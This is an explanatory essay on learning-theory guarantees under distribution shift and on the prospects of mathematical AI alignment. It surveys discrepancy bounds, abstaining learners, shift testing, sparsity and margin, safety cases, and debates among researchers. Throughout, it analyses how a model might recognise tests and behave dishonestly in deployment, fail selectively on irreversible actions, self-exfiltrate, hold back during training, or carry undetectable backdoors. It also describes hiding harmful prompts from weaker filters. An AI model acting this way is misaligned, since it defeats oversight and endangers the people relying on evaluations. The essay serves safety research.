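Shai Ben-David and colleagues found a way to get a guarantee even when inputs in use are new. Starting in 2006, they measured the difference between two distributions by whether the rules under consideration could exploit it. In one standard version, the discrepancy compares how often two rules disagree in training with how often they disagree in use, and takes the largest gap for any pair of rules in the class. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest total error, in training plus use, that any single rule achieves. Then

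$$\text{err}_{\text{use}}(h)\le \text{err}_{\text{train}}(h)+\text{discrepancy}+\lambda.$$

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the rule with the smallest total error. If $h$ is wrong in use, then either $f^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use is at most their rate in training plus the discrepancy, and in training they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and the discrepancy gives the bound.

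For example, suppose the training inputs are the even numbers up to 1,000, the inputs in use are the odd ones, and each rule outputs "yes" for numbers above some cut-off. Every input in use is new, so the density ratio is infinite. But two rules disagree only on the numbers between their cut-offs, and the counts of odd and even numbers in that range differ by at most one. Since there are 500 inputs of each kind, the discrepancy is only 1/500, or 0.002.

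In the photo example, the two rules never disagree in training and always disagree in use, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. Aaronson and colleagues say that the condition for a useful bound is virtually never met in the cases people care about. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that all known algorithms for computing discrepancy take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

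A class that contains both an honest rule and one that misbehaves whenever the input shows no sign of a test also has a discrepancy of 1. If every test-recognising rule in the class misbehaved on at most one real input in a million, those rules would add very little to the discrepancy, and the bound would correctly give a low error rate. A low error rate would still not be reassuring if the rare failure occurred when the model had a chance to copy itself to an outside server.

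### Declining to answer

A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, because its training data contained none. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use this example to motivate a learner that can decline to answer. Their method needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled inputs from real use:

1. Find a rule $h$ that fits the training examples.
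2. Look for another rule $c$ that also fits all of them but disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the unlabelled inputs.
3. If there is one, decline every input on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and repeat step 2 with the inputs that are left. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. When the search stops, $h$ must be right on nearly all the remaining inputs in the batch. If it weren't, the true rule, which fits the training data, would disagree with $h$ too often, and the search would have found it or another such rule.

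The theorem makes no assumption about how the inputs in use differ from those in training. With $n$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled examples, let

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the method answers wrongly on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon^*$ of inputs in use, and declines to answer on at most a fraction $\varepsilon^*$ of inputs from the training distribution. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon^*$ is 1%, this requires about 1.8 billion examples of each kind. The constants are probably loose, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes any method needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples, which is 10 million here.

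In an experiment on handwritten letters, the training data contained only lower-case letters, while the test data mixed lower and upper case. A version of the method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it declined were capitals.

The method assumes that the right answer to a given input never changes, and that the true rule is in the class. If the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs in both settings, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals much below $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%, ignoring constants.

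The theorem also doesn't limit what fraction of inputs the method declines in use. That fraction can exceed the fraction declined in training by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 1 if they have no inputs in common. With a test-recognising model, the honest rule and the dishonest one agree on every test and differ in use, so the search finds the pair and declines every real input on which they differ. This is safe, but if they differ on every real input, the developer has a model that answers only test questions.

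The refusals also have to come from separate software that the developer controls, because a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave can't be relied on to refuse.

### Testing for a shift before release

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the learner reject a whole deployment instead of individual inputs. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment, then either rejects the deployment or accepts it and outputs a rule. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, the rule's error in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. Completeness means that the learner almost certainly accepts if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

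This is much easier than measuring the discrepancy. Suppose the true rule divides a plane with a line through the origin, and the training data fix the line's angle to within one degree on either side. The answer is uncertain only in two opposite wedges, each two degrees wide. If the training inputs are spread evenly in all directions, 1.1% of them fall in the wedges. The learner counts how many of the inputs seen in use fall in the wedges and rejects if there are too many. It doesn't matter how the other inputs have moved.

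Another method checks whether each input variable, and each product of up to $k$ variables, has the same mean in use as in training. If all the means match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. This works for any class of rules that polynomials of degree $k$ approximate closely enough from above and below.

The table shows how the running time depends on the class, for inputs with $d$ variables (not the VC dimension here).

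| Rules | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, a family that includes the bell curve | Polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces, if one fits perfectly | Normally distributed | $d^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
| Decision trees of size $s$ | Uniform yes-or-no variables | $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ |
| Monotone rules | Uniform yes-or-no variables | At least $2^{\Omega(d)}$ |

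A rule is monotone if turning a variable from "no" to "yes" never turns the answer from "yes" to "no". Ordinary learning of monotone rules takes roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$ steps, so for some classes checking for a shift takes far more steps than learning does. With 100 variables and constants of 1, learning takes about a thousand steps and checking takes about $10^{30}$. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), a follow-up on rules that combine several halfspaces, gives faster algorithms and lower bounds for algorithms that use only statistical averages of the data.

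Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the distribution has not changed, so the learner may reject a harmless shift. In the photo example, a learner that compares averages would reject because of the yellow pixel, even if its classifier recognised cats perfectly.

Rejection is the correct result for a model that can recognise tests, because the test data fit both the honest rule and the dishonest one. Whichever rule the learner chose would be wrong in use if the other were true. A sound learner must therefore reject if its class contains both rules and they differ often enough in use.

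The danger is that the class leaves out the dishonest rule. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables are random except that the number of "yes" values is always even in tests and odd in use. Every average of up to nine variables is then the same in both settings, so a learner that compares averages only up to $k=9$ would accept. But a model that computes the parity of all ten variables could distinguish a test from real use every time.

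### Rules that depend on few features

None of these methods can choose between two rules that fit the training data equally well, though people do this all the time. In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Aaronson and colleagues' version means green until January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue, but everyone expects them to stay green.

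Aaronson and colleagues explain this with sparsity, the number of input features a rule depends on. "Emeralds are green" depends only on the type of stone, but "emeralds are grue" also depends on the date. A learner that allows only rules that depend on one feature will choose green.

Their main theorem concerns rules that depend on at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $A$ be the set of features used by either the true rule $f$ or the learned rule $h$. With

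$$m\ge C\,\frac{d_k+k\log n}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

examples, where $d_k$ is the VC dimension once the $k$ features are fixed, every sparse rule that fits the training data will probably have an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in use, provided the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution in both settings. The other features can change in any way at all. The proof is short, because neither $f$ nor $h$ notices a change outside $A$, so their rate of disagreement stays the same.

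Not knowing which features matter adds little to $d_k$. If a rule uses five features out of a million, the term $k\log n$ is only about 69. The theorem also has a version for when the features in $A$ shift somewhat. It replaces $\varepsilon$ with $r\varepsilon$ in the formula, where $1/r$ has the same role as $W$ but applies only to those features. If no sparse rule is perfect, dividing by $r$ also magnifies the errors. With $r=1/200$, errors that add up to 0.1% can become 20% in use.

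Aaronson and colleagues used US census data to train a simple model on people in California to predict who earned over \$50,000, then tested it on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, many of them probably irrelevant. The model's accuracy on Californians rose as it used more columns. Its accuracy on Texans peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and then fell, just as the model began to use columns that differed more between the two states. The researchers describe this as an association because they couldn't check the theorem's condition directly.

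The theorem fails if $h$ uses a feature that changes. Suppose the true rule is $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always 0 in training. The rule "$x_1$, reversed if $x_2$ is 1" fits the training data perfectly, but it is always wrong if $x_2$ is always 1 after training. It is therefore not enough to require that the distribution stay the same on the features the true rule uses.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of features. Goodman argued that "grue" seems needlessly complicated only because we grew up with "green". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) would find "green" complicated, since to them it would mean "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards". Aaronson and colleagues answer that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. This is less clear for a neural network, because its first layer usually mixes all its inputs together.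 They therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, whatever the weights.

This extension needs a limit on how wildly a rule can vary with each sum. Consider the rule that multiplies an input by a number $w$, rounds down, and answers 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. With $w=0.625$, the inputs 2, 4 and 8 give 1.25, 2.5 and 5, so the answers are 1, 0 and 1, which are the binary digits of 0.625. By choosing $w$, you can get any answers you like on 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite and fitting the data proves nothing about other inputs. ReLU networks of a fixed size can't do this. For classes that include such networks, Aaronson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the VC dimension that grows only linearly with the number of inputs.

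Sparsity excludes test recognition only if the limit on features leaves no room for one more than the honest rule needs. This is possible in the emerald example, where the honest rule uses one feature and the dishonest rule uses two. But a language model's honest answer to a question depends on most of the words in the question and on much else. If the honest rule needs 1,000 features, a limit that allows it is unlikely to exclude a rule with 1,001. With a million features to choose from, the extra one adds only 14 to the term $k\log n$.

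### Maximum margin

Aaronson has also suggested explaining generalisation with a maximum-margin principle. For rules that compare a weighted sum with zero, this means choosing the boundary farthest from the nearest training example. This is equivalent to choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares that put every example's weighted sum at least 1 away from zero on the correct side. Aaronson and colleagues list the principle's role outside the training distribution as an open problem, and mention a 2023 finding that the attention mechanism in transformers is biased towards maximum-margin solutions.

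A small example shows an obstacle to such a theorem. Let $y$ be the honest answer, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $t$ be $+1$ in tests and $-1$ in use. Suppose a network computes two features, $y$ and $ty$, and adds them with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. In tests both features equal $y$, so the score is $(w_1+w_2)y$. The smallest weights that sum to 1 are $\frac12$ and $\frac12$. With these weights, the score in use is $\frac12y-\frac12y=0$, which favours neither the honest answer nor its opposite.

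If the network represents the dishonest feature at twice the size, as $2ty$, the smallest weights are 0.2 and 0.4. The score in use is then $0.2y-0.8y=-0.6y$, which is wrong every time. If it represents the feature at half the size, the weights are 0.8 and 0.4, and the score in use is $0.8y-0.2y=0.6y$, which is right every time. The principle favours whichever feature is larger inside the network, so its result depends on feature size, much as the result in Goodman's problem depends on vocabulary. It therefore excludes the dishonest rule only if training makes signs of a test less prominent than the question.

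### What training would have to guarantee

More tests can't rule out that a model is honest only in tests. Suppose that, among models that would pass every test, training produces 99 that are always honest for each one that is honest only in tests. Since both kinds always pass, a model that has passed a million tests still has a 1% chance of being honest only in tests. To lower that number, the developer needs an assumption about training's inductive bias, meaning which rules it tends to produce among those that fit the data equally well.

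The assumption has to be about the training process, not about which explanation the developer finds simplest. When statisticians fit a rule to census data, they can insist on a sparse one. In a language model, gradient descent makes the choice, and a developer who prefers the simple hypothesis "the model is honest" hasn't made it any more likely to be true. Any one of the following would exclude the dishonest rule:

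- The model can't compute any feature that distinguishes tests from use. The AISI results make this hard to believe of current models.
- The model can compute such a feature, but training never makes its behaviour depend on it. This is what a sparsity or margin theorem would have to show for real networks.
- Some training inputs look to the model exactly like real use, and the developer knows the right behaviour for them. This makes $W$ finite.

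Developers can work towards the last condition by sampling real conversations after release, having people or trusted software label the right behaviour, and training on the results. If such conversations make up 1% of the training data, $W$ is at most 100. The model can't tell while answering whether anyone will check its answer. However, this controls only the average error. A model that takes a million actions a day with an error rate of 0.1% makes a thousand mistakes a day, and one that waits for a single opportunity may need to misbehave only once. AISI's *Learning Theory*, the institute's list of open problems in this field, asks whether such methods could work on candidate actions before the model carries them out.

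Another approach is to alter the model's internal activity during a test so that it no longer treats the situation as a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to do this, because a deceptive model that is aware of evaluations could appear harmless until deployment. The resulting tests are informative only if the change removes every sign the model uses to recognise a test and leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged, and no theorem guarantees either condition.

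AISI also asks which optimisers and architectures favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour, and in which toy settings, the simplest possible, failure out of distribution is the most probable result of training. A theorem about such a setting would at least show what kind of assumption is missing. The Alignment Research Center hopes to predict a model's behaviour from a mechanistic explanation of its weights. This would not need an assumption about training, because it would examine the rule the model actually learned.

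Another, more direct problem on the list, "eliciting bad contexts", is whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the inputs on which it would misbehave. A developer who could construct these inputs could add them to the training data, and the ordinary theorems would then cover them. No method can work for every model if secure signatures exist, because the weights of a model with the signature backdoor described earlier don't help anyone construct a trigger.

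## Whether solving formal subproblems justifies optimism

A theorem about one of these problems doesn't by itself show that advanced AI will go well. To get from solved problems to that conclusion, you need at least five premises:

1. The formal statement captures the safety property that people care about.
2. Someone can prove it.
3. Its assumptions hold for real systems.
4. The solved problems together cover the main dangers.
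5. Developers use the results.

The argument works only if all five premises hold, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the argument has about a 33% chance of working. AI could still turn out safe for reasons other than the theorems.

### Testing the premises

A theorem can be correct without capturing the property it was meant to capture. The 2022 proof about undetectable backdoors is still valid, but its definition did not require a backdoor to be strong, and in one construction the owner's key turned out to be useless. Good behaviour in general is much harder to define than a backdoor, and, as Aaronson said about debate, formalising "this AI will be nice" may be most of the problem. Theorists mostly work on narrower properties, so showing that an AI will behave well in other respects requires other arguments.

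Some of the narrower statements also remain unproved. Irving helped design prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, he said nobody can currently prove that scalable oversight would keep working for a superintelligence, even in a toy model. He expects obfuscated arguments to cause problems for every version of scalable oversight, including those in which a model criticises its own answers.

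Whether the assumptions hold is often an empirical question that nobody has studied. For example, several protocols for checking a single AI need computations that tolerate some wrong answers, but no one has measured how many real tasks tolerate them. Irving draws hope from physics, where engineers can describe a steel beam without a theory of its atoms. A theory of alignment might similarly use rough assumptions about how a model reasons and ignore the details of its architecture. But engineers can check their description by loading a beam until it bends, and nobody can yet run a comparable test on a superintelligence.

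Each method leaves gaps. Debate, for instance, doesn't stop a model from deliberately holding back during training. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Combining approaches helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have a 40% chance of working, and any one of them would be enough. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If all three fail whenever a model can recognise a test, that chance could be as low as 40%.

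Developers may not use a method even when it works, as OpenAI's unused watermark shows. According to Irving, the leading laboratories do hardly any theory, although they now say they want to. He attributes this to decades of successful experiments. He also thinks that the training methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. A company in a race can't easily accept a method that is two to ten times slower, though it might during a temporary pause.

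RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is more hopeful about adoption. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai founded it to develop AI systems with safety guarantees that people can analyse before deployment. They argue that safety concerns already delay some releases, so a method that provides more assurance without making a model less useful would save developers trouble. This seems right when a release depends on the guarantee, but no release depended on the watermark.

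### Asymptotic guarantees

The best reply to these objections is that a theorem doesn't have to support the whole conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute argued this in 2025. Its alignment team sketches safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. It then tries to turn those steps into separate research problems and fund specialists to work on them.

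For some of the steps, the institute wants asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a process will produce a system with a certain property if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. Researchers would then need separate evidence that real training approaches this limit. The institute chose this approach because tests on current models may be too weak to show that much stronger ones are safe, while full formal verification may be too hard. Evidence about a model's behaviour and internals would support other parts of the case.

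This makes several of the premises easier to meet. The formal statement only has to capture honesty, which the institute considers easier to define than the rest of alignment. People could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm, and could use it for alignment research without worrying about sabotage, though its honest answers could still be wrong. Experiments can test the assumptions. A written safety case also makes it easier to see which dangers the theorems don't cover.

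A guarantee of this kind is of little use if it requires more resources than anyone has. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor that grows eightfold with every extra subclaim. The institute wrote in 2025 that it was far from being able to build a safety case on asymptotic guarantees.

It also raised a more troubling objection to its own plan, that a sufficiently advanced model might select the cases on which it fails. Learning theory usually guarantees success on a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases and treats the failures as random.

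Suppose a model takes a million actions, 100 of which give it an opportunity to do irreversible damage, and the theorem guarantees that it fails on at most one action in 10,000. If the failures are random, the expected number among those 100 actions is at most 0.01. But the bound allows 100 failures in total, so a model that fails selectively could fail on all 100 dangerous actions and behave perfectly on the rest.

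A developer could try to make $\varepsilon$ so small that the theorem permits no failures. In this example, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below one in a million and keep shrinking as the model took more actions. The developer could also try to prevent the model from identifying which actions matter, but that is as hard as preventing it from detecting a test.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on scalable oversight

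In August 2026, Irving debated these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at the ILIAD III conference. By then Irving had left the institute and co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence. The two began by taking turns to state beliefs the other might reject, and held a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

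Yudkowsky opened by saying he expected superalignment (aligning AI much more capable than people) to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution's work was supposed to help, and spent the rest of the debate on scalable oversight.

Irving disagrees, though not because he is confident in current methods. He told 80,000 Hours that the laboratories' mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise, and he distrusts extrapolating from it. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write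 horrible racist poems. Better models may generalise better, but he thinks the laboratories rely on this too much.

He uses Go to illustrate what goes wrong when the supervisor is weaker than the model. A Go program trained for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A model trained against a human-level judge could similarly become good at satisfying the judge and bad at the task.

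Theory is meant to give researchers some information about superintelligence before it exists. Irving would write a mathematical model of an AI with superhuman abilities, add a known obstacle such as obfuscated arguments, and prove that one training method fails while another succeeds. A laboratory could then try the better method on real systems. This goal is much more modest than proving that a real model is safe. It also depends less on the five premises, because a result that helps developers avoid one bad method is useful even if it covers only one danger.

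More broadly, Irving hopes that training has a good basin of attraction, meaning a range of starting points from which it moves towards good behaviour. If a model is already close enough to good when it starts helping to supervise its own training, its corrections might bring it closer still. There could also be a bad basin, where reward hacking leads to more reward hacking, and some training methods might have no good end state. To study this, he suggests training a small model along many branching paths and saving perhaps a thousand versions, so researchers can see where training could enter either basin and which methods steer it.

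Irving says "we're not going to make it" if training instead has to hit a precise target. In that case his view is close to Yudkowsky's, so much of their disagreement may be about how much room for error there is. A good toy model could give some evidence about this, though Irving says it wouldn't give full confidence.

But Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions, so a proof that a good method exists wouldn't refute it. People would still have to choose the method, pay for it and wait for it. Irving thinks there are probably fewer than ten people who could slow AI development if they all agreed to, including the heads of AI companies and some national leaders. He says they should have done so already.

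### Whether impossibility theorems justify pessimism

If theorems about what is possible don't establish that AI will be safe, theorems about what is impossible might seem to establish that it won't. Aran Nayebi has proved some of the most general ones. In Nayebi's model, $N$ agents, human or artificial, exchange messages until they approximately agree on $M$ objectives. They have to agree to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the worst case, even perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power must exchange at least on the order of

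$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. For one person, one AI, 1,000 objectives and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/1,000, this comes to about 40,000 bits if the hidden constant is 1, or five kilobytes. That is no obstacle.

The amount of communication becomes a problem when it also depends on $D$, the number of distinguishable states of the world. Under some natural conditions on how the agents communicate, they need on the order of $MN^2D$ bits. If the objectives depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, $D$ is about a million and the total is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. With 100 such facts, $D$ is about $10^{30}$ and the task is infeasible. Agents with limited computing power, which learn about the world by sampling it, can need resources that grow exponentially in $D$, so even 20 facts could be too many for them.

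Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for ideally rational agents, it will be at least as hard in the real world. This is true if the real world presents an equally difficult case. In an extreme version of the worst case, every state of the world has its own unrelated objective. Human values seem far more structured, since people can usually apply them to situations they have never seen. The exponential bound comes from events so rare that sampling almost never finds them, and such events are unlikely to matter unless an adversary can cause them.

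A language model also gets much of its information about human values before anyone tries to align it. Thirty trillion tokens of training text contain roughly $10^{15}$ bits. Nayebi answers that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. But bits a model picks up from existing text take far less human effort to obtain than bits people supply one judgment at a time.

Nayebi also does not conclude that alignment is hopeless. The bounds suggest choosing a small set of objectives, and Nayebi proposes corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. In a formal model, an agent is corrigible if it has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with its assigned task last. Nobody has shown how to train a language model to have such objectives, so this result has the same limitation as the optimistic ones.

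No procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something catastrophic, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. But Nayebi proved that an efficient procedure can still audit behaviour over a limited period. Cryptographers including Goldwasser showed in 2025 that, under standard assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't always recognise harmful prompts, because an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. The US standards agency NIST (2026) took a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI security as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems.

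Hardness in the worst case also doesn't settle how hard typical cases are. 3-SAT is NP-complete, but if you write down 3,000 random clauses on 1,000 variables, simple algorithms usually find a solution quickly. With 6,000 random clauses, the expected number of solutions is

$$2^{1000}\left(\tfrac78\right)^{6000}\approx 2^{-156},$$

so there is almost certainly no solution. Yet nobody knows an efficient way to prove this for a particular formula of that kind, however many variables it has.

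Safety claims are more like the second case, since they assert that no bad input exists. The example suggests that a proof could be infeasible for typical systems as well as specially constructed ones, even where a good estimate is easy to make. This supports the Alignment Research Center's decision to seek estimates instead of proofs. However, the estimate assumes that the clauses are random, so it would be wrong if someone had secretly built in a solution.

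### When proofs become cheap

In 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. They proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which was posed in 2002 and, if P ≠ NP, determines how well efficient algorithms can approximate many optimisation problems. In November they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss a research plan just because it depends on a hard proof.

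Irving expects AI to help alignment theory more than experimental work, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. That makes proofs easier to train a model on than research that needs human judgment. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI for this reason. RESI will also use AI throughout its research, to write proofs and to look for flaws in definitions.

In the earlier calculation, making the proof certain raises the chance that the whole argument works from 33% to only 41%. All the remaining doubt then comes from the other four premises, and choosing the right statement to prove becomes the limiting step.

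The famous theorems of 2026 don't show that AI can do this step. People had stated those conjectures decades earlier, and many experts had examined them. Statements about alignment are newer and often turn out to be wrong in some simple way. The Alignment Research Center discarded two versions of its no-coincidence conjecture before settling on reversible circuits. An AI prover could speed up this kind of work by finding a trivial solution overnight, which would save researchers months on a bad definition. But if a definition has no such flaw, someone still has to judge whether it describes the danger.

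Deciding what to prove is harder to delegate to an untrusted AI than writing the proof. A computer can check every line of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it is honest. But an AI that also chooses what to prove could pick a true statement that sounds reassuring and leaves out the dangerous case, and the proof would still pass the check.

RESI's founders expect progress to start with definitions, as it did in cryptography. People improvised early codes, then repeatedly broke and patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and invented systems that met the definitions under stated assumptions. According to RESI, these systems have withstood decades of attack.

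Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies are urging a rapid move to new public-key systems. Some of the old hardness assumptions look much weaker than they did, but the definition of a secure signature hasn't changed, so engineers can look for a replacement that meets the same standard. A good definition of AI safety could likewise remain useful even if the assumptions behind a particular system weakened.

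An important difference is that cryptographers design the systems they prove things about and can add whatever structure a proof needs, whereas developers train a language model and then try to find out what it does. RESI's plan to build safety into the design would make the analogy with cryptography closer, but developers would have to change how they build models.

### What mathematicians expect to add

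Some mathematicians have moved into the field because of these developments. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He was worried about the dangers of AI and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. In September he launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is scientific director.

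Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's theoretical foundation precisely and rigorously. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, MAISI will develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks. Quantifying these risks doesn't itself make AI safer, and a more precise estimate could be higher than current guesses. It could still help people decide which dangers to work on and whether a model is safe enough to release.

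MAISI also plans to bypass academic peer review so that it can publish faster, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Computer-checked proofs reduce the need for referees but don't eliminate it. An anonymous reviewer noticed that the paper on pseudorandom codes relied on an assumption already known to be false. A proof checker would have accepted the argument, because the theorem followed from the assumption.

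Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle inspired the Alignment Research Center, joined MAISI's scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he is not an expert and is less worried than Tsimerman. He joined because he doesn't know how worried to be and wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He agrees with Tsimerman that mathematicians have suitable training. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term.

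The case for working on the theory anyway is that even a small contribution could be very valuable. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of human extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify expecting success, because the average would be the same if extinction were otherwise certain and the research had a one in a thousand chance of preventing it.

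## What the theorists say about AI risk, and whether their research shaped it

Aaronson, Barak and Christiano, like Tsimerman, have said publicly how worried they are about AI and why, so readers can check whether their research influenced their views.

### Aaronson in 2022 and 2023

Aaronson had followed the debate about AI risk since about 2006 and says he neither fully accepted the worry nor dismissed it. He told Filan that he stayed out of the field because a scientist needs a research programme, however important the problem is. After joining the field in 2022, he described his position as "reform" alignment, in contrast to the "orthodox" version led by Yudkowsky.

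In his lecture that November, Aaronson said that he and Yudkowsky had swapped places. Yudkowsky had spent two decades telling people to work on alignment and now put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 99%, just as Aaronson was starting to find alignment exciting. Aaronson gave no probability of his own, but said he might be 20 years behind and would "eventually catch up and become doomerist too".

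Aaronson's main argument in the lecture was that researchers might as well concentrate on worlds where AI improves gradually. Yudkowsky could answer any safety proposal by saying that a smarter AI would have foreseen it, and if that is always true, no research will help. In the gradual worlds, an AI that tries to kill everyone and fails badly comes before one that succeeds, and people can learn from the failure. This is a sensible way to choose a project, but it doesn't make the gradual worlds more likely. Aaronson said separately that he also found gradual improvement more plausible, and he later pointed out to Filan that GPT's mathematics was improving in stages, much as a student's does. He presented his watermark in the lecture but didn't cite it as a reason.

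The following March, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave what he called an emotional answer. Being told to fear something because it is alien and very clever reminded him of the bullies and school administrators of his childhood. He also rejected the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he cites the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted the better scientists. As he admits, this evidence is about humans, and an AI might learn all of moral philosophy without caring about it.

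The essay is also the source of a much-repeated figure of 2%. In his previous post, Aaronson had described a "Faust parameter", meaning the largest risk of existential catastrophe he would run if the reward were finding out the truth about the deepest questions people have asked. He put his own at perhaps 0.02. Some readers took this for his estimate of the risk. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why the risk was only 2%, Aaronson replied with an actual estimate, which happened to be about the same. He gave a probability of around 2% that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction.

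Aaronson's 2% estimate applies to a narrow question. He put the chance of existential catastrophe this century from all causes far higher, and expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, though he wrote that people could still dispute how much AI was to blame. He also thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in destroying it. Later that month, Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed Aaronson at 2%, Christiano at 10–20% and Yudkowsky above 90%. Such lists are hard to interpret because the people on them have often answered different questions.

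The essay mentions Aaronson's research only in a conversation with friends who asked how he could defend working at OpenAI. He told them about watermarks and cryptographic backdoors. They urged him to keep going and asked why he didn't seem sadder while he did it. Nobody in the conversation treated the research as a reason to expect a better outcome.

This silence is only weak evidence that the research didn't matter to him. He was writing for a general audience, and people don't always know what changed their minds. If you start at even odds that his estimate depended on his research, and think that someone whose estimate did would mention this in half of their essays on risk, then one essay that doesn't mention it lowers the probability from a half to a third. Further essays count for less, since authors tend to repeat their reasons.

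In the interview with Filan, published that April, Aaronson said he would change his mind if an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. He could also imagine joining the doomers if people had a test on which they could recognise superhuman performance, had agreed in advance which scores would be dangerous, and saw from the trend that the next models would reach those scores. For the test, he suggested open mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis or P versus NP, because people can recognise a solution they couldn't have found.

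Here his field seems to have shaped his thinking, since NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He also used complexity theory to defend working on modest problems. Nobody knows how far away a proof of P ≠ NP is, but people have solved many problems that any proof would probably have to solve. He thought making language models safer was similar progress on the larger problem. The comparison gives a reason to do the work, but it doesn't show whether the work will be finished in time.

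### Five scenarios without probabilities

In the same month, Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, sorted the possible futures into five extreme cases:

| World | What AI becomes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | A disappointment that stalls or costs too much | Limited effects, good or bad |
| Futurama | A tool as important as the industrial revolution | Large benefits overall |
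| AI-Dystopia | The same as in Futurama | Surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite |
| Singularia | A self-improving alien civilisation | Abundance, provided by benevolent AIs |
| Paperclipalypse | The same as in Singularia | Extinction |

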